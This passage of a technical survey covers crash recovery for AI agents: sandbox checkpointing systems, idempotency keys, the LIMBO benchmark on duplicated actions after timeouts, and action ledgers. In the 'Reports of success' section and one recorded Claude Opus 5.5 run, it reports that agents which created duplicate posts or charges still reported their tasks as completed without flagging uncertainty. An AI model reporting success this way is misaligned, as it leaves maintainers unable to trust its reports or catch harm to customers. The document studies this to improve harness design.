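2. **Observing the changes.** A monitor on the host records which files have changed, which processes have started or ended, and whether the surviving processes have written to memory. It ignores short-lived processes that have already ended.
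3. **Choosing the checkpoint.** Crab saves the files, the running programs, both or neither.
4. **Saving while the model is thinking.** The proxy has already forwarded the agent's request, so the checkpoint usually finishes before the reply arrives. If it doesn't, Crab holds back the reply and gives that checkpoint priority over those whose agents are still waiting for the model.

When only the files or only the memory has changed, Crab pairs a new copy of that part with the latest copy of the other. If one turn starts an idle server and the next edits a guide, the second checkpoint combines the new files with the earlier copy of the server's memory. A busy server writes to memory constantly, so a job like the library upgrade would probably need full checkpoints more often than the averages Wu and colleagues report.

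A harness inside the sandbox also changes its memory every turn. Crab ignores those changes to avoid dumping memory constantly, so a restored harness can be behind its files. Suppose turn 2 writes "a" to a file and turn 3 adds "b". If Crab restored the files from turn 3 and the harness from turn 2, the harness would add "b" again, leaving "abb". To prevent this, the proxy recognizes the harness's repeated requests and answers them from its record until the harness has caught up, so the finished commands don't run again.

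When the harness is outside the sandbox, Crab records each command before passing it on. If the sandbox fails before the command finishes, Crab restores the last checkpoint and runs the command again, so the agent receives a normal result.

Repeating a command automatically after a crash works well for the package manager in the library upgrade. The half-written lock file disappears, and the package manager starts again from a clean folder. But repeating the command that sends the announcement could send it twice, because the service may have accepted the first request. The model can't guard against the duplicate, since Crab has hidden the crash from it. An operator should exclude commands that change outside services from automatic repetition.

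### Crab's main evaluation

The main evaluation was larger than the 50-task test and used only replay. For each of three agents, Wu and colleagues recorded 100 tasks that the agent could solve, then replayed them with one crash per task.

| Recovery method | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow CLI on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
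| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Restart | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Full checkpoint after every turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crab | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Saving files alone was enough on SWE-bench, which tests the agent's final code change and seldom depends on programs left running. An operator whose agents do only that kind of work may not need process checkpoints.

The other reliable methods were slower than Crab. With 96 Claude Code sandboxes on one host, tasks took 126 seconds without crashes or checkpoints. With one crash, they took 127 seconds using Crab, 201 seconds using restarts, and 476 seconds using full checkpoints after every turn. Full checkpoints were slow because they overloaded the disks, but with 16 sandboxes they added no noticeable delay. Tasks using Crab finished within 1.9% of the crash-free time in every setting.

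Crab's accuracy depends on its monitor catching every change. Wu and colleagues labeled 2,063 turns by hand and found no misses, but only 99 of those turns changed a running program. The monitor also recorded some unnecessary file changes, which only caused extra snapshots.

The checkpoints in these tests were on the host's own disks, so they wouldn't help if the whole host were lost. In a separate trial, Wu and colleagues kept the sandboxes on shared network storage and simulated a cloud provider reclaiming machines with 60 seconds' notice. Saving and restoring a sandbox took a median of 0.71 seconds. If a host failed without notice, the agent would have to resume from the last checkpoint that reached shared storage.

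### DeltaBox's layers and frozen processes

Crab reduces the number of checkpoints, whereas *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces the resources each one needs. It is designed mainly for agents that search by trying one approach, returning to an earlier state and trying another. In the paper's recordings, an average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file data.

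DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers, and programs can write only to the top one. A checkpoint freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. A rollback switches to the chosen checkpoint's layers and adds a new empty one. Linux's standard layered file system can't change its stack while programs have files open, so Dong and colleagues modified it. If a program opened a file before a checkpoint and writes to it afterward, the change goes to the new top layer and doesn't alter the saved version.

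To checkpoint memory, DeltaBox uses `fork`, the Linux operation that a process uses to duplicate itself. While the agent is waiting for the model, its process forks and DeltaBox freezes the duplicate. The two processes share each memory page until one of them writes to it, so little is copied. To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox forks the frozen process, which stays available for another attempt. CRIU also writes a slower copy to disk in the background.

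| Mean time | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10.83 ms | Making a checkpoint, except for the disk copy |
| 1.86 ms | Restoring from the frozen process |
| 9.29 ms | Restoring from the disk copy when the frozen process is no longer available |

The 10.83 milliseconds don't delay the agent, because it is waiting for the model anyway. The program can run again after 9.29 milliseconds, but most of its memory loads later, when the program accesses it.

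On the same workload, E2B, a sandbox system built on Firecracker, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. But E2B saves an entire virtual machine, so each attempt can have its own kernel, while DeltaBox's attempts share one.

DeltaBox performed these restores inside a virtual machine that was still running, so none of the figures is a crash-recovery time. If the machine fails, DeltaBox loses the frozen processes and its in-memory cache of recent disk copies, and recovery has to start a new machine before it can use the copy on disk.

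The fastest restore also requires the agent's process to have a single thread and no child processes, because `fork` doesn't copy other threads or child processes. If the test server is running as a child process, DeltaBox would have to use the disk copy.

Frozen processes also take up memory. Without a limit, memory use grew 4.7 times over 28 checkpoints and would eventually have used up the virtual machine's memory, which could cause the out-of-memory kills that a recovery system is supposed to help with. DeltaBox can cap the number of frozen processes and discard those it hasn't used recently. It can also skip checkpoints after commands that only read, such as `grep`. It identifies these commands by their text, but assumes that any command it doesn't recognize makes changes, and it saves changed files however it classifies the command.

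### Matching files to memory

Restoring files and memory together avoids the mismatch in the PostgreSQL example, but only if both copies date from the same moment. DeltaBox follows three rules to ensure that they do:

- It makes a checkpoint only after the agent's process has finished an action and is waiting for its next command, so that no file is half written.
- It registers a checkpoint as the last step. If a crash interrupts the process, the unfinished checkpoint is never available to restore. A restore that needs the disk copy also waits until CRIU has finished writing it.
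- It gives a restored process no commands until both its memory and its files are in place.

Crab similarly publishes a checkpoint only after combining its parts, and marks an interrupted one as failed. The next turn can't begin until the current checkpoint is complete.

Background programs are harder because a database, for example, can write to disk while the agent is waiting for the model. If it writes after the file snapshot but before the memory dump, the two copies won't match. Planarian prevents this by freezing the container's whole control group until it has saved both. Crab's published design relies on saving at the end of the turn and doesn't mention a freeze that covers both steps.

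Checks after a restore can catch some mismatches. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which describes a training system for agents that use graphical programs, checks that the restored server responds and can produce a screenshot. Additional tests compare observations and task results from before and after the restore. The paper acknowledges that passing these checks doesn't prove the two states are the same.

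### Clocks, connections and random numbers

Even a perfect copy can cause trouble, because the world has moved on since the checkpoint.

A restored Firecracker machine starts with its clock at the time of the snapshot. If the snapshot was taken 10 seconds into an agent's 60-second lease and the machine resumes an hour later, the agent will calculate that it has 50 seconds left. The database company Prisma describes a newer Firecracker setting, `clock_realtime`, that moves the clock forward during a restore. In UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock*, a specification for virtual machines, the host instead supplies the information the machine needs to calculate the correct time. A process that Crab restores reads the host's current time, but may still hold a deadline or an access token that has expired.

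Network connections need renewing after a restore because the computer at the other end may have closed the connection or received more data since the checkpoint. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* closes the old connections during a restore, so each copy has to open its own. DeltaBox keeps the agent's connection to the model in a separate process that it doesn't roll back. AWS's *Working with snapshots* advises developers to check every connection when a machine starts, although Amazon's software libraries usually reconnect automatically.

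Random numbers are the most serious security problem. Programs use them to create passwords, session tokens and unique identifiers. If a checkpoint includes the internal state of a random number generator, the restored program may repeat the numbers the original produced after the checkpoint. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) examines this problem in AWS Lambda, which can start many copies of one saved machine.

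Restoring a snapshot after a crash can also repeat identifiers that should be unique. Firecracker's documentation classes a snapshot as secure to use if the original machine never runs again after the snapshot and only one copy resumes. But a machine that crashes has normally kept working since its last checkpoint, and outside services may have seen the identifiers it generated in that time. The documentation classes this case as potentially insecure, even if the original has stopped before the copy starts. For example, the restored agent might give a new request the same "unique" number as an earlier one, and the service might discard the new request as a duplicate.

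UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a partial remedy in which the host gives each virtual machine a random number and changes it whenever it restores or copies the machine. According to Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones*, Linux has reset its random number generator in response to this change since version 5.18. The machine runs briefly before the reset, and some programs have their own generators, which Linux doesn't reset. VMClock has a similar counter that programs can watch directly, and Firecracker updates it before the machine resumes. But Chalios warns in *docs*, a 2026 change to Firecracker's documentation, that random numbers and tokens already in a program's memory are still copied, and that users have to deal with them.

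These signals also apply only to whole virtual machines. When DeltaBox rolls back a process inside a running machine, the machine's number presumably stays the same. The kernel's random numbers stay fresh because DeltaBox doesn't roll back the kernel, but a program with its own random number generator gets no signal from the host. The harness should therefore notify programs of each restore, or restart them if they can't renew their state. AWS provides a hook that lets developers replace unique values each time a machine starts.

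A memory snapshot is also sensitive because it contains every password and key the programs held in memory. Firecracker checks part of the snapshot for accidental damage but does not otherwise verify the files, and its documentation recommends encrypting and authenticating them. A stolen snapshot reveals less if the real keys stay outside the sandbox, as Anthropic and OpenAI can arrange by giving programs placeholders instead.

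### Letting the agent roll back its own mistakes

Wu and colleagues also considered giving agents a rollback tool for ordinary mistakes. They examined two successful Terminal-Bench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 had spent much of its time cleaning up, and estimated how long the runs would have taken with a one-second rollback in place of each cleanup.

In the first run, the agent was starting a virtual machine and spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing earlier attempts. Rollback would have cut the time from 434 seconds to 307. In the second run, the agent repeatedly sorted documents into the wrong folders. Rollback would have saved 36% of the tokens but only 3% of the time, because the agent spent most of its time working out what had gone wrong.

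No agent used the tool in this trial, so the trial doesn't show whether an agent would know when to roll back or which checkpoint to choose. The time saved in the first run is also doubtful. Much of the delay came from a process that survived repeated kill signals and kept a port occupied. Crab would have to get rid of the same process before restoring the sandbox, and that might take much longer than a second.

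AgentRewind's experiments are better evidence that agents can use rollback, although AgentRewind restores only files and the conversation. Planarian gave agents a tool that also restores running programs. In a Mario game, an agent that could retry from saved points scored 15 times as much as one that couldn't. But platform games especially favor rollback, because a player who can return to the moment before each fatal jump will get further.

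### What stays outside the checkpoint

The recovery boundary separates the state that a checkpoint restores from the state it leaves unchanged. Although DeltaBox is described as a sandbox checkpoint, its boundary excludes the virtual machine's kernel, the process that handles network connections, and files outside the task's repository. A package the agent installed outside the repository would therefore remain after a rollback, as it can with AgentRewind.

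Neither system covers outside services, as *Safe to Resume?* also notes. Dong and colleagues say that after a restore, the agent can repeat harmless requests such as package downloads, but that database writes need help from the service or a compensating action to undo their effects. Both systems can also restore old approvals and results of checks stored in the sandbox, which may no longer be valid.

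Planarian extends rollback to some outside databases. Before changing a row, its proxy saves the old value as part of the same database transaction. A rollback then reverses the changes, starting with the latest. This assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, and the proxy refuses any request it can't reverse. Rollback would protect a customer database from a mistaken update, but an agent couldn't send the announcement through the proxy, since nobody can unsend it.

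## Requests that time out but may have succeeded: the LIMBO experiment

Nobody can unsend the announcement in the library upgrade, so the agent has to avoid sending it twice. But the agent can't tell from the timeout alone whether the service never executed the request, executed it but the reply was lost, or will execute it later because the request is still on its way.

The agent can confirm that the request succeeded by finding the announcement in the service's list of recent posts. An empty list doesn't prove that it failed, because the request may still take effect and some lists take minutes to update.

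The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the agent sends with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however often the agent repeats it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, worked out where each choice leads. Applied to the example, their analysis gives the number of announcements that subscribers eventually receive:

| Agent's choice | Never executed | Still on its way | Executed, but not visible yet |
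|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

RetryBench counts a resend as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the original request ended without effect and can't have one later. A resend with neither is a mistake, even if it happens to produce only one announcement.

### Six services and a hidden record

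*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) introduces LIMBO, a test environment for measuring what agents do in this situation. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, databases and software deployment. The agent gets one of twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release on two platforms or billing several customers, and LIMBO injects one of twelve kinds of fault into a chosen request. Some faults leave it unclear whether the request took effect, while others, such as a message that the agent has sent too many requests, are unambiguous.

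LIMBO runs on a simulated clock, so an agent can wait an hour without delaying the experiment. The agent can also ask a simulated operator, who knows what happened to the failed requests and answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent reports whether it completed the task and lists any actions it is unsure about.

A grading program then compares the task with a record, hidden from the agent, of every effect. A run counts as an exactly-once success if every required effect is in place, nothing unrelated is damaged, and no action happened more often than the task required. Refunding a double charge doesn't help, because the customer was still charged twice. Exactly-once success is hard because the client must act both at least once and at most once. As AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains, a client can easily act at most once, by sending one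 request, or at least once, by resending until it gets a confirmation.

In September 2026, Li tested nine models from five providers in a minimal harness, and also tested some of them in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. The experiments produced 25,930 graded runs.

### Why checking first isn't enough

Suppose the announcement service doesn't accept keys, and the agent's rule is to check after a timeout and resend if it finds nothing. Li proves that no such rule is safe if a request may arrive arbitrarily late.

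1. In situation A, the service never executes the original request. Only another request can complete the task, so an agent that always completes it must resend at some point. Say that it does so within ten minutes of the timeout.
2. In situation B, the original request takes effect an hour after the timeout. Until then, every check gives the same result as in A.
3. The agent therefore has the same information in both situations during those ten minutes, and its rule makes it resend in B as well.
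4. When the original request takes effect, subscribers get a second announcement.

Making the agent wait longer doesn't fix the rule, because a request can always be delayed longer than the agent waits. A better model doesn't fix it either, because the proof covers any rule that depends only on what the agent can observe. An agent can avoid the duplicate by never resending, but then it fails in situation A.

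In LIMBO's standard version of this fault, the request takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it. If the call times out after 30 seconds, events might run as follows:

| Time since sending | Event | Announcements published |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent sends the announcement | 0 |
| 0:30 | The request times out | 0 |
| 0:35 | The agent checks the recent posts and finds nothing | 0 |
| 0:40 | The agent sends it again and gets a success message | 1 |
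| 1:30 | The original request takes effect | 2 |

In one recorded run that followed this pattern, Claude Opus 5.5 was announcing a software release on LinkedIn when the request timed out. It looked through the recent posts and published the announcement again, which left two LinkedIn posts for the same release. It then opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported the task as completed.

This would change if the service guaranteed that every request takes effect within two minutes or not at all. The agent could then wait until 2:00, check, find the post and move on. On one of LIMBO's platforms, though, new posts can take three minutes to appear in the list, so the agent would have to wait until 5:00.

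Agents that did wait tended to start counting too early. With the slow list, an agent that waits three minutes after the timeout checks at 3:30, but the post took effect at 1:30 and may not appear in the list until 4:30. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a late request created a duplicate, and 99% of them were using services with slow lists.

### Why repeating the same key works

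Li's other proof is shorter. Suppose the agent attaches a key to the original request and repeats the request with the same key until it gets a reply. The service executes each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. However many copies arrive, there can't be more than one announcement. Because the agent keeps sending until the service confirms, there can't be fewer than one either. In the timeline above, the service would recognize the key at 1:30 and publish nothing. (For a batch of changes that stopped partway, the service must also be able to continue from where it stopped.)

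A key also protects against a network that delivers one request twice. The agent can't catch that fault by checking after an error, because it sees only a success message.

The original request has to include the key, however. If an agent adds one only when it resends, the service cannot connect the two requests.

### Duplicates by type of fault

The results below are for the minimal harness and exclude GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the experiment.

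| What happened | What the agent saw | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the reply was lost | A timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the server reported an error | A general server error | 8% | 47% |
| Still on its way | A timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models handled lost replies almost perfectly because they checked whether the request had executed before resending it. Checking first didn't work when the request was still on its way. When a request had not executed, agents completed the task 99% of the time, so caution didn't keep them from finishing the work.

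Li estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in duplicates. When an immediate check could reveal the outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53% of the variation the analysis could explain. When it couldn't, the model accounted for only 8%, and the service's features, such as whether it accepted keys, accounted for 81%. The harness made almost no difference in either case.

The duplication rate for late requests still depended somewhat on the model. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them, while the other frontier models duplicated 46% to 72%. In one recorded run, Astra asked the operator about a LinkedIn post instead of guessing, and avoided a duplicate.

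Agents also created fewer duplicates on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on services that offered a check but no key (about 30%). With nothing to check, frontier agents asked the operator 87% of the time. When they could check, they trusted the result even though it couldn't reveal a late request. The difference is partly an artifact of LIMBO's reliable operator, but it suggests that tool descriptions should explain that an empty list doesn't rule out a late request. When Li removed the statements about delays from the descriptions, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%.

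### Giving every service a key

In its normal setup, LIMBO accepts keys only for billing and one social platform. Li then reran four of the models with keys available for every action that would otherwise be unsafe to repeat. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs with a fault. They fell from 61% to 9% when the request was still on its way, and from 74% to 7% when it was delivered twice. Agents used a key in 98% of these runs without being specifically told to.

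The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents retried a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries of requests originally sent without a key, 68% produced one. Twice, an agent changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1", and both retries produced duplicates. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and override any different key the model supplies.

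*RetryBench* gives another reason not to leave this choice to the model. Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna that a request had timed out and gave it the valid key, which it used correctly in all 40 trials. When they also showed it an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", it used the valid one in only 10 of 40. Changing the invalid key's label to "Alternative key string" raised that to 39. Two stronger models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time, so this may be a weakness of smaller models. But a real log may well contain keys from several requests, and a harness can look up the right one without reading labels.

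### Retries and checks added by software

Many programs use client libraries that resend failed requests automatically. When Li added this behavior below the agent, with up to three hidden retries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost reply led to a duplicate before any sign of a problem reached the model. Automatic retries are safe if they reuse the same idempotency key. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the company's Ruby library, which does this.

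A more careful harness checks whether a timed-out request succeeded before resending it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that does this and reports that it improves reliability without changes to the model. In LIMBO, a similar wrapper raised exactly-once success from 59% to 62% for the weakest of four models but didn't help the other three, which were already checking.

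Li also tested a fuller safeguard that attached keys where it could, checked again after any documented delay, and blocked repeats it couldn't verify. This raised the weakest model to 76%, but it also raised GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate on late requests from 50% to 71%. The safeguard told the model that it would check before any identical retry, and the model then asked the operator in 3% of runs, down from 12%. But the safeguard couldn't detect late requests either. A harness that can't establish an outcome should tell the model so, rather than say it will run a check that may miss the request.

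### Reports of success

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of these runs, and in 80% of them it both reported completion and listed nothing as uncertain. A maintainer reading such a report would have had no reason to look for a second announcement.

This isn't evidence that the agents were lying. After a double delivery, the agent had seen only success. After a timeout, though, it had seen an earlier request go unanswered, so it should have listed the action as uncertain even if the retry appeared to work. The harness can add that warning itself, since it can detect which requests timed out.

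### Where the key should come from

LIMBO's agents kept their conversations through each fault, so they could look back and find the key they had used. An agent that restarts after a crash may not be able to, so its harness has to create and save keys without relying on the model's memory.

A common method is to compute the key from the request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's ID, the task type and the request body, which produces a short code that is always the same for the same input. This works if the harness resends a saved request. If the model writes the request again, it may change "Version 4.2 is out" to "Version 4.2 is now available". The hash then changes, and the service publishes both. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a related problem. Agents that restarted from a checkpoint invented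 new reference numbers for payments they had already made.

Keys based on content can also block actions that the task requires. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. In 30 of 143 cases, the recovery did harm that remained at the end, usually by repeating a change. Keys based on content would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of those 30 cases, depending on how strict the comparison was. But they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 runs. For example, an agent that had emptied a shopping cart needed to add the same product again.

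Asking the model for the key isn't reliable either. In a pilot by Trofimov and Novikov with 17 runs and a small model, 6 recoveries did harm when there were no keys and 5 did when the model supplied them. The model usually invented a new key for the same action. LIMBO's agents did much better, probably because most were stronger and they resent single requests, while the pilot's model rewrote whole blocks of code.

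The key can also be based on the action's place in the workflow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example `run-42/step-9`, which stays the same however the model words the request. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* recommends the same approach. This works only if the steps keep their numbers. If the restarted agent reruns a test first, the announcement may become step 10 and get a new key.

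For the library upgrade, the harness could create the key when the maintainer approves the announcement, because the approval identifies one intended action. It should save the key with the exact request before sending it. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* similarly advises developers to generate a random key in a separate step whose result the system saves, since otherwise the key changes when the program replays. After a crash, the new harness can send the saved request with the saved key, without asking the model to rewrite the request.

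Saving the exact request matters because a service may refuse a repeated key if the rest of the request has changed, as Stripe does by returning an error. The refusal prevents a duplicate, but the harness still has to work out what to do next.

The harness should also create and store the key outside the sandbox, where restoring a checkpoint can't erase or repeat it. Even then, the key only prevents repetition. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) found that suppressing duplicates didn't reveal what had happened to an interrupted action. The next section covers action ledgers, which are used to determine that.

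### Keys in real services

On real services, idempotency keys expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and then treats a request with the same key as new. Mastodon, a social network where the maintainer might well announce a release, stores them for up to an hour. If the harness crashes at 1 a.m. and the maintainer restarts it at 8 a.m., reusing the Mastodon key no longer protects against a duplicate post. The harness should therefore save each key's expiry time with the key, and treat a request whose key has expired as if it never had one.

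Services can also implement keys incorrectly. Campbell (2022), in *Fix idempotency when database writes are slow*, described such a fault in Mastodon. When the database was slow, the server published a post, but the proxy in front of it reported a timeout before the server had recorded the key. Apps that retried with the same key could then publish the post again. Li's proof assumes that a service never repeats an action when a request is retried with the same key.

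Many services accept idempotency keys for only some actions. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists card payments, subscription billing and requests that record revenue among the actions that accept them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't make up for the missing keys. Under its July 2026 revision, a client that loses the connection during a request can't resume it. MCP's *Key Changes* (2026) tells the client to issue the request again with a new ID, so a tool that used the ID to recognize repeats would miss this one.

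Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* treats disconnecting as cancellation, but asks the server only to stop work "as soon as practical". By then the announcement may already be out. Li suggests that such protocols should define a standard argument for idempotency keys, provide a way to look up the result of every write, and document limits on how late a request can take effect.

### When the service doesn't accept keys

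If the announcement service offers no key, the agent can wait before checking, stop, or ask a person.

Li tested waiting with four models. The harness held back any repeat request until a set time after the original, allowed for slow lists, and then checked. The table gives the rate of exactly-once success.

| Policy | Request takes effect after 90 seconds | Request takes effect after 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average run time in the second case |
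|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every action, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

For the 90-second delay, a two-minute wait was enough to reach 99%, better than keys as the agents used them. Waiting therefore works well when the service documents a short limit, but without one the operator has to guess how long to wait. Li chose the delays of up to two hours, so the 84% doesn't predict what an hour's wait would achieve with a real service.

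Stopping prevents duplicates but may leave the work undone. AWS's durable-execution software has a setting that makes it confirm it has saved a record of a step's start before running the step. If a crash interrupts the step, the software raises an error instead of running it again. Developers also have to turn off automatic retries. AWS says the step then runs exactly once, but "at most once" would be accurate, because a crash just after the record is saved could prevent the step from ever running.

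*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes a system that also stops by default and lets a human operator decide whether to retry. If the operator allows a retry, the system logs that decision. Each request under way at the time of the crash can then run at most one extra time, so the operator knows the most duplication a retry can cause.

A person can often find out more than the agent. The maintainer could look in a subscriber's inbox or contact the company that runs the service. But a real maintainer may be asleep, and may not be able to see a request waiting in the company's queue. LIMBO's operator always answered in 15 minutes, except in one test where the operator never replied, so its results probably overstate how well asking a person works.

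Its instructions also made the agents more careful than they might be in ordinary use. Every task ended with a sentence telling the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests. The weaker models accounted for most of the first increase. A maintainer who just asks an agent to "announce the release" should expect duplicate rates closer to the higher figures.

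Which risk to take depends on the action. If the announcement matters and a second copy would only annoy people, the maintainer might tell the agent in advance to wait an hour, check and resend. For a payment to a supplier, stopping is usually better, since the supplier will ask about a missing payment but may not mention an extra one.

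## Finding out what happened after a crash: a test of action ledgers

Stopping after an unanswered payment request prevents a double payment, but somebody still has to find out whether the supplier got the money. An action ledger, a durable record of the agent's actions in the outside world, makes that easier. The harness writes each entry before sending the request and completes it once the outcome is known.

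In November 2026, Song Xu tested such a ledger by interrupting it in ten different ways, as *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* describes.

### One action through the ledger

Suppose the harness in the library upgrade uses Xu's full design, and the announcement service accepts idempotency keys and lets the harness look up earlier requests. The announcement then goes through six steps:

1. The harness checks that the maintainer's approval is still valid.
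2. It reserves an entry in the ledger under the action's own identifier.
3. It marks the entry as in flight.
4. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
5. It saves evidence of the result, sealed with a code that exposes later changes.
6. It marks the entry as complete and links it to the evidence.

| The harness dies just after | What it leaves behind | What a new harness can establish |
|---|---|---|
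| Checking the approval | No entry | The request never went out |
| Reserving the entry | A reserved entry | The request never went out |
| Marking it in flight | An entry in flight | Nothing, without querying the service |
| Sending the request | An entry in flight | Nothing, without querying the service |
| Saving the evidence | An entry in flight, with evidence | The outcome, so it can complete the entry |
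| Completing the entry | A complete entry | The outcome, so it won't send the request again |

The ledger looks the same whether the harness crashed just before sending the announcement or just after. Only reconciliation can distinguish the two cases. In Xu's runtime, the harness queries the service to find out whether the action took effect. If the query is inconclusive, the action stays unresolved.

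Reconciliation is easier if the entry contains the right details. *Your Agent Needs a Write-Ahead Log*, a blog post from March 2026, recommends saving the step's identifier, the tool and its arguments, the key, the conditions the agent observed beforehand, and the evidence that would show the step succeeded. For the announcement, that evidence might be a post titled "Version 4.2" on the project's page. The blog post also warns against relying on the agent's own notes, because a line such as "invoice already sent" could be a fact, an outdated summary or a guess from a failed run.

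### Ten faults and seven versions

Xu used a small database in place of an outside service. It could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's status if the case still had the expected status. The database recorded every change separately from the ledger, so Xu could compare the two records.

Xu tested four versions of the runtime with ten faults. Some were crashes after the reservation, just before the effect or just after it. Others were lost or delayed replies, repeated requests, invalid permission, and errors in saving the evidence or the completion. The rest were pauses, forced stops and tampering with the evidence.

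| Version | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Fail-open | None; it acts even without valid permission |
| Fail-closed | It refuses to act without valid permission |
| Fail-closed with a log | It also saves permissions and an ordinary log to disk |
| Full | It also has the ledger, idempotency keys, reconciliation and sealed evidence |

Three reduced versions of the full runtime each lacked something: the ledger's reservations and completion records, reconciliation, or the sealing of evidence.

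No model ran during the trials. Xu had recorded 96 responses from two models to 24 made-up cases, and every version received the same ones. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, more than half of them without any fault. The main comparisons gave the same counts on both systems:

| What Xu counted | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions carried out | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100, fail-open |
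| Repeated effects after a crash or a repeated request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200, each simpler version |
| Orphaned effects | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170, without the ledger parts |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300, without the ledger parts |
| Unknown outcomes after a crash that followed an effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100, without reconciliation |

An orphaned effect is a change that exists at the service but has no final entry in the ledger. A version without completion records can hardly make a final entry, so the 170 out of 170 result follows almost directly from the definition. The drop in successful recoveries is better evidence that the ledger helps. But Xu removed four ledger functions together, so the study can't show which of them matter.

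Results this uniform show how the software behaves by design, but they can't be used to estimate how often real crashes cause trouble, because the 96 responses contained only 42 distinct requests, repeated many times, and the whole test ran on one machine against a database that Xu controlled. Xu hasn't released the code, so others can't yet repeat the test.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says a believable recovery test needs confirmation that each intended fault occurred, and a naive version that should duplicate effects, to prove that the faults are severe enough. Xu's simpler versions serve as the naive version. Xu's original trials with lost or delayed replies had no confirmation that the faults occurred, so Xu classed all 500 trials on each system as unknown and ran a separate set. In the new set, each simpler version repeated the effect in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version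 in none.

The simpler versions didn't repeat every effect because some requests failed when sent a second time. In the new set, they repeated every alert and ticket update but no status changes. A second request to move a case from "open" to "closed" failed because the case was no longer open. An agent can use the same protection on any service that accepts conditional requests, even if it doesn't accept keys.

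The permission check had the least overhead of the safeguards. The simple fail-closed version blocked all 100 unauthorized actions, as the full version did, and ran no slower than the fail-open version. The check matters after a crash because a restarted harness may still have an approval that has since expired.

### Why preventing duplicates isn't recovery

The version without reconciliation still had the ledger and the keys, and it never repeated an effect. But after each of the 100 crashes that followed an effect, it couldn't tell whether the effect had occurred. In the library upgrade, subscribers would get one announcement, but the ledger would list it as in flight indefinitely. The agent couldn't report the release as announced, and the maintainer wouldn't know whether to announce it by hand.

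After a crash, it is often right for the harness to send the request again with the same key, since a good service returns the original result for a repeated request. Xu's runtime doesn't resend unfinished actions, so the 100 unknown outcomes are partly a consequence of its design. But resending makes sure the action happens, and the maintainer may no longer want it to. If the tests have since revealed a serious bug in version 4.2, the harness must be able to check whether the announcement already went out, without sending it. The key may also have expired.

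A ledger can't prevent duplicates by itself either. *Nexus* (2026), which describes a system for running agents on different kinds of machines, tested this with a six-stage job. The researchers crashed the agent after an outside service had saved the third stage but before the agent had recorded it. Over six runs, an agent with no journal repeated 18 stages, three in each run. A journal that blocked automatic repetition left six duplicates once the caller retried, and there were also six when the service was listed in the settings as supporting reconciliation but ignored the keys. An operator should therefore test a service's support for keys before relying on it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that saving a request locally can't replace a missing record of duplicates at the receiver.

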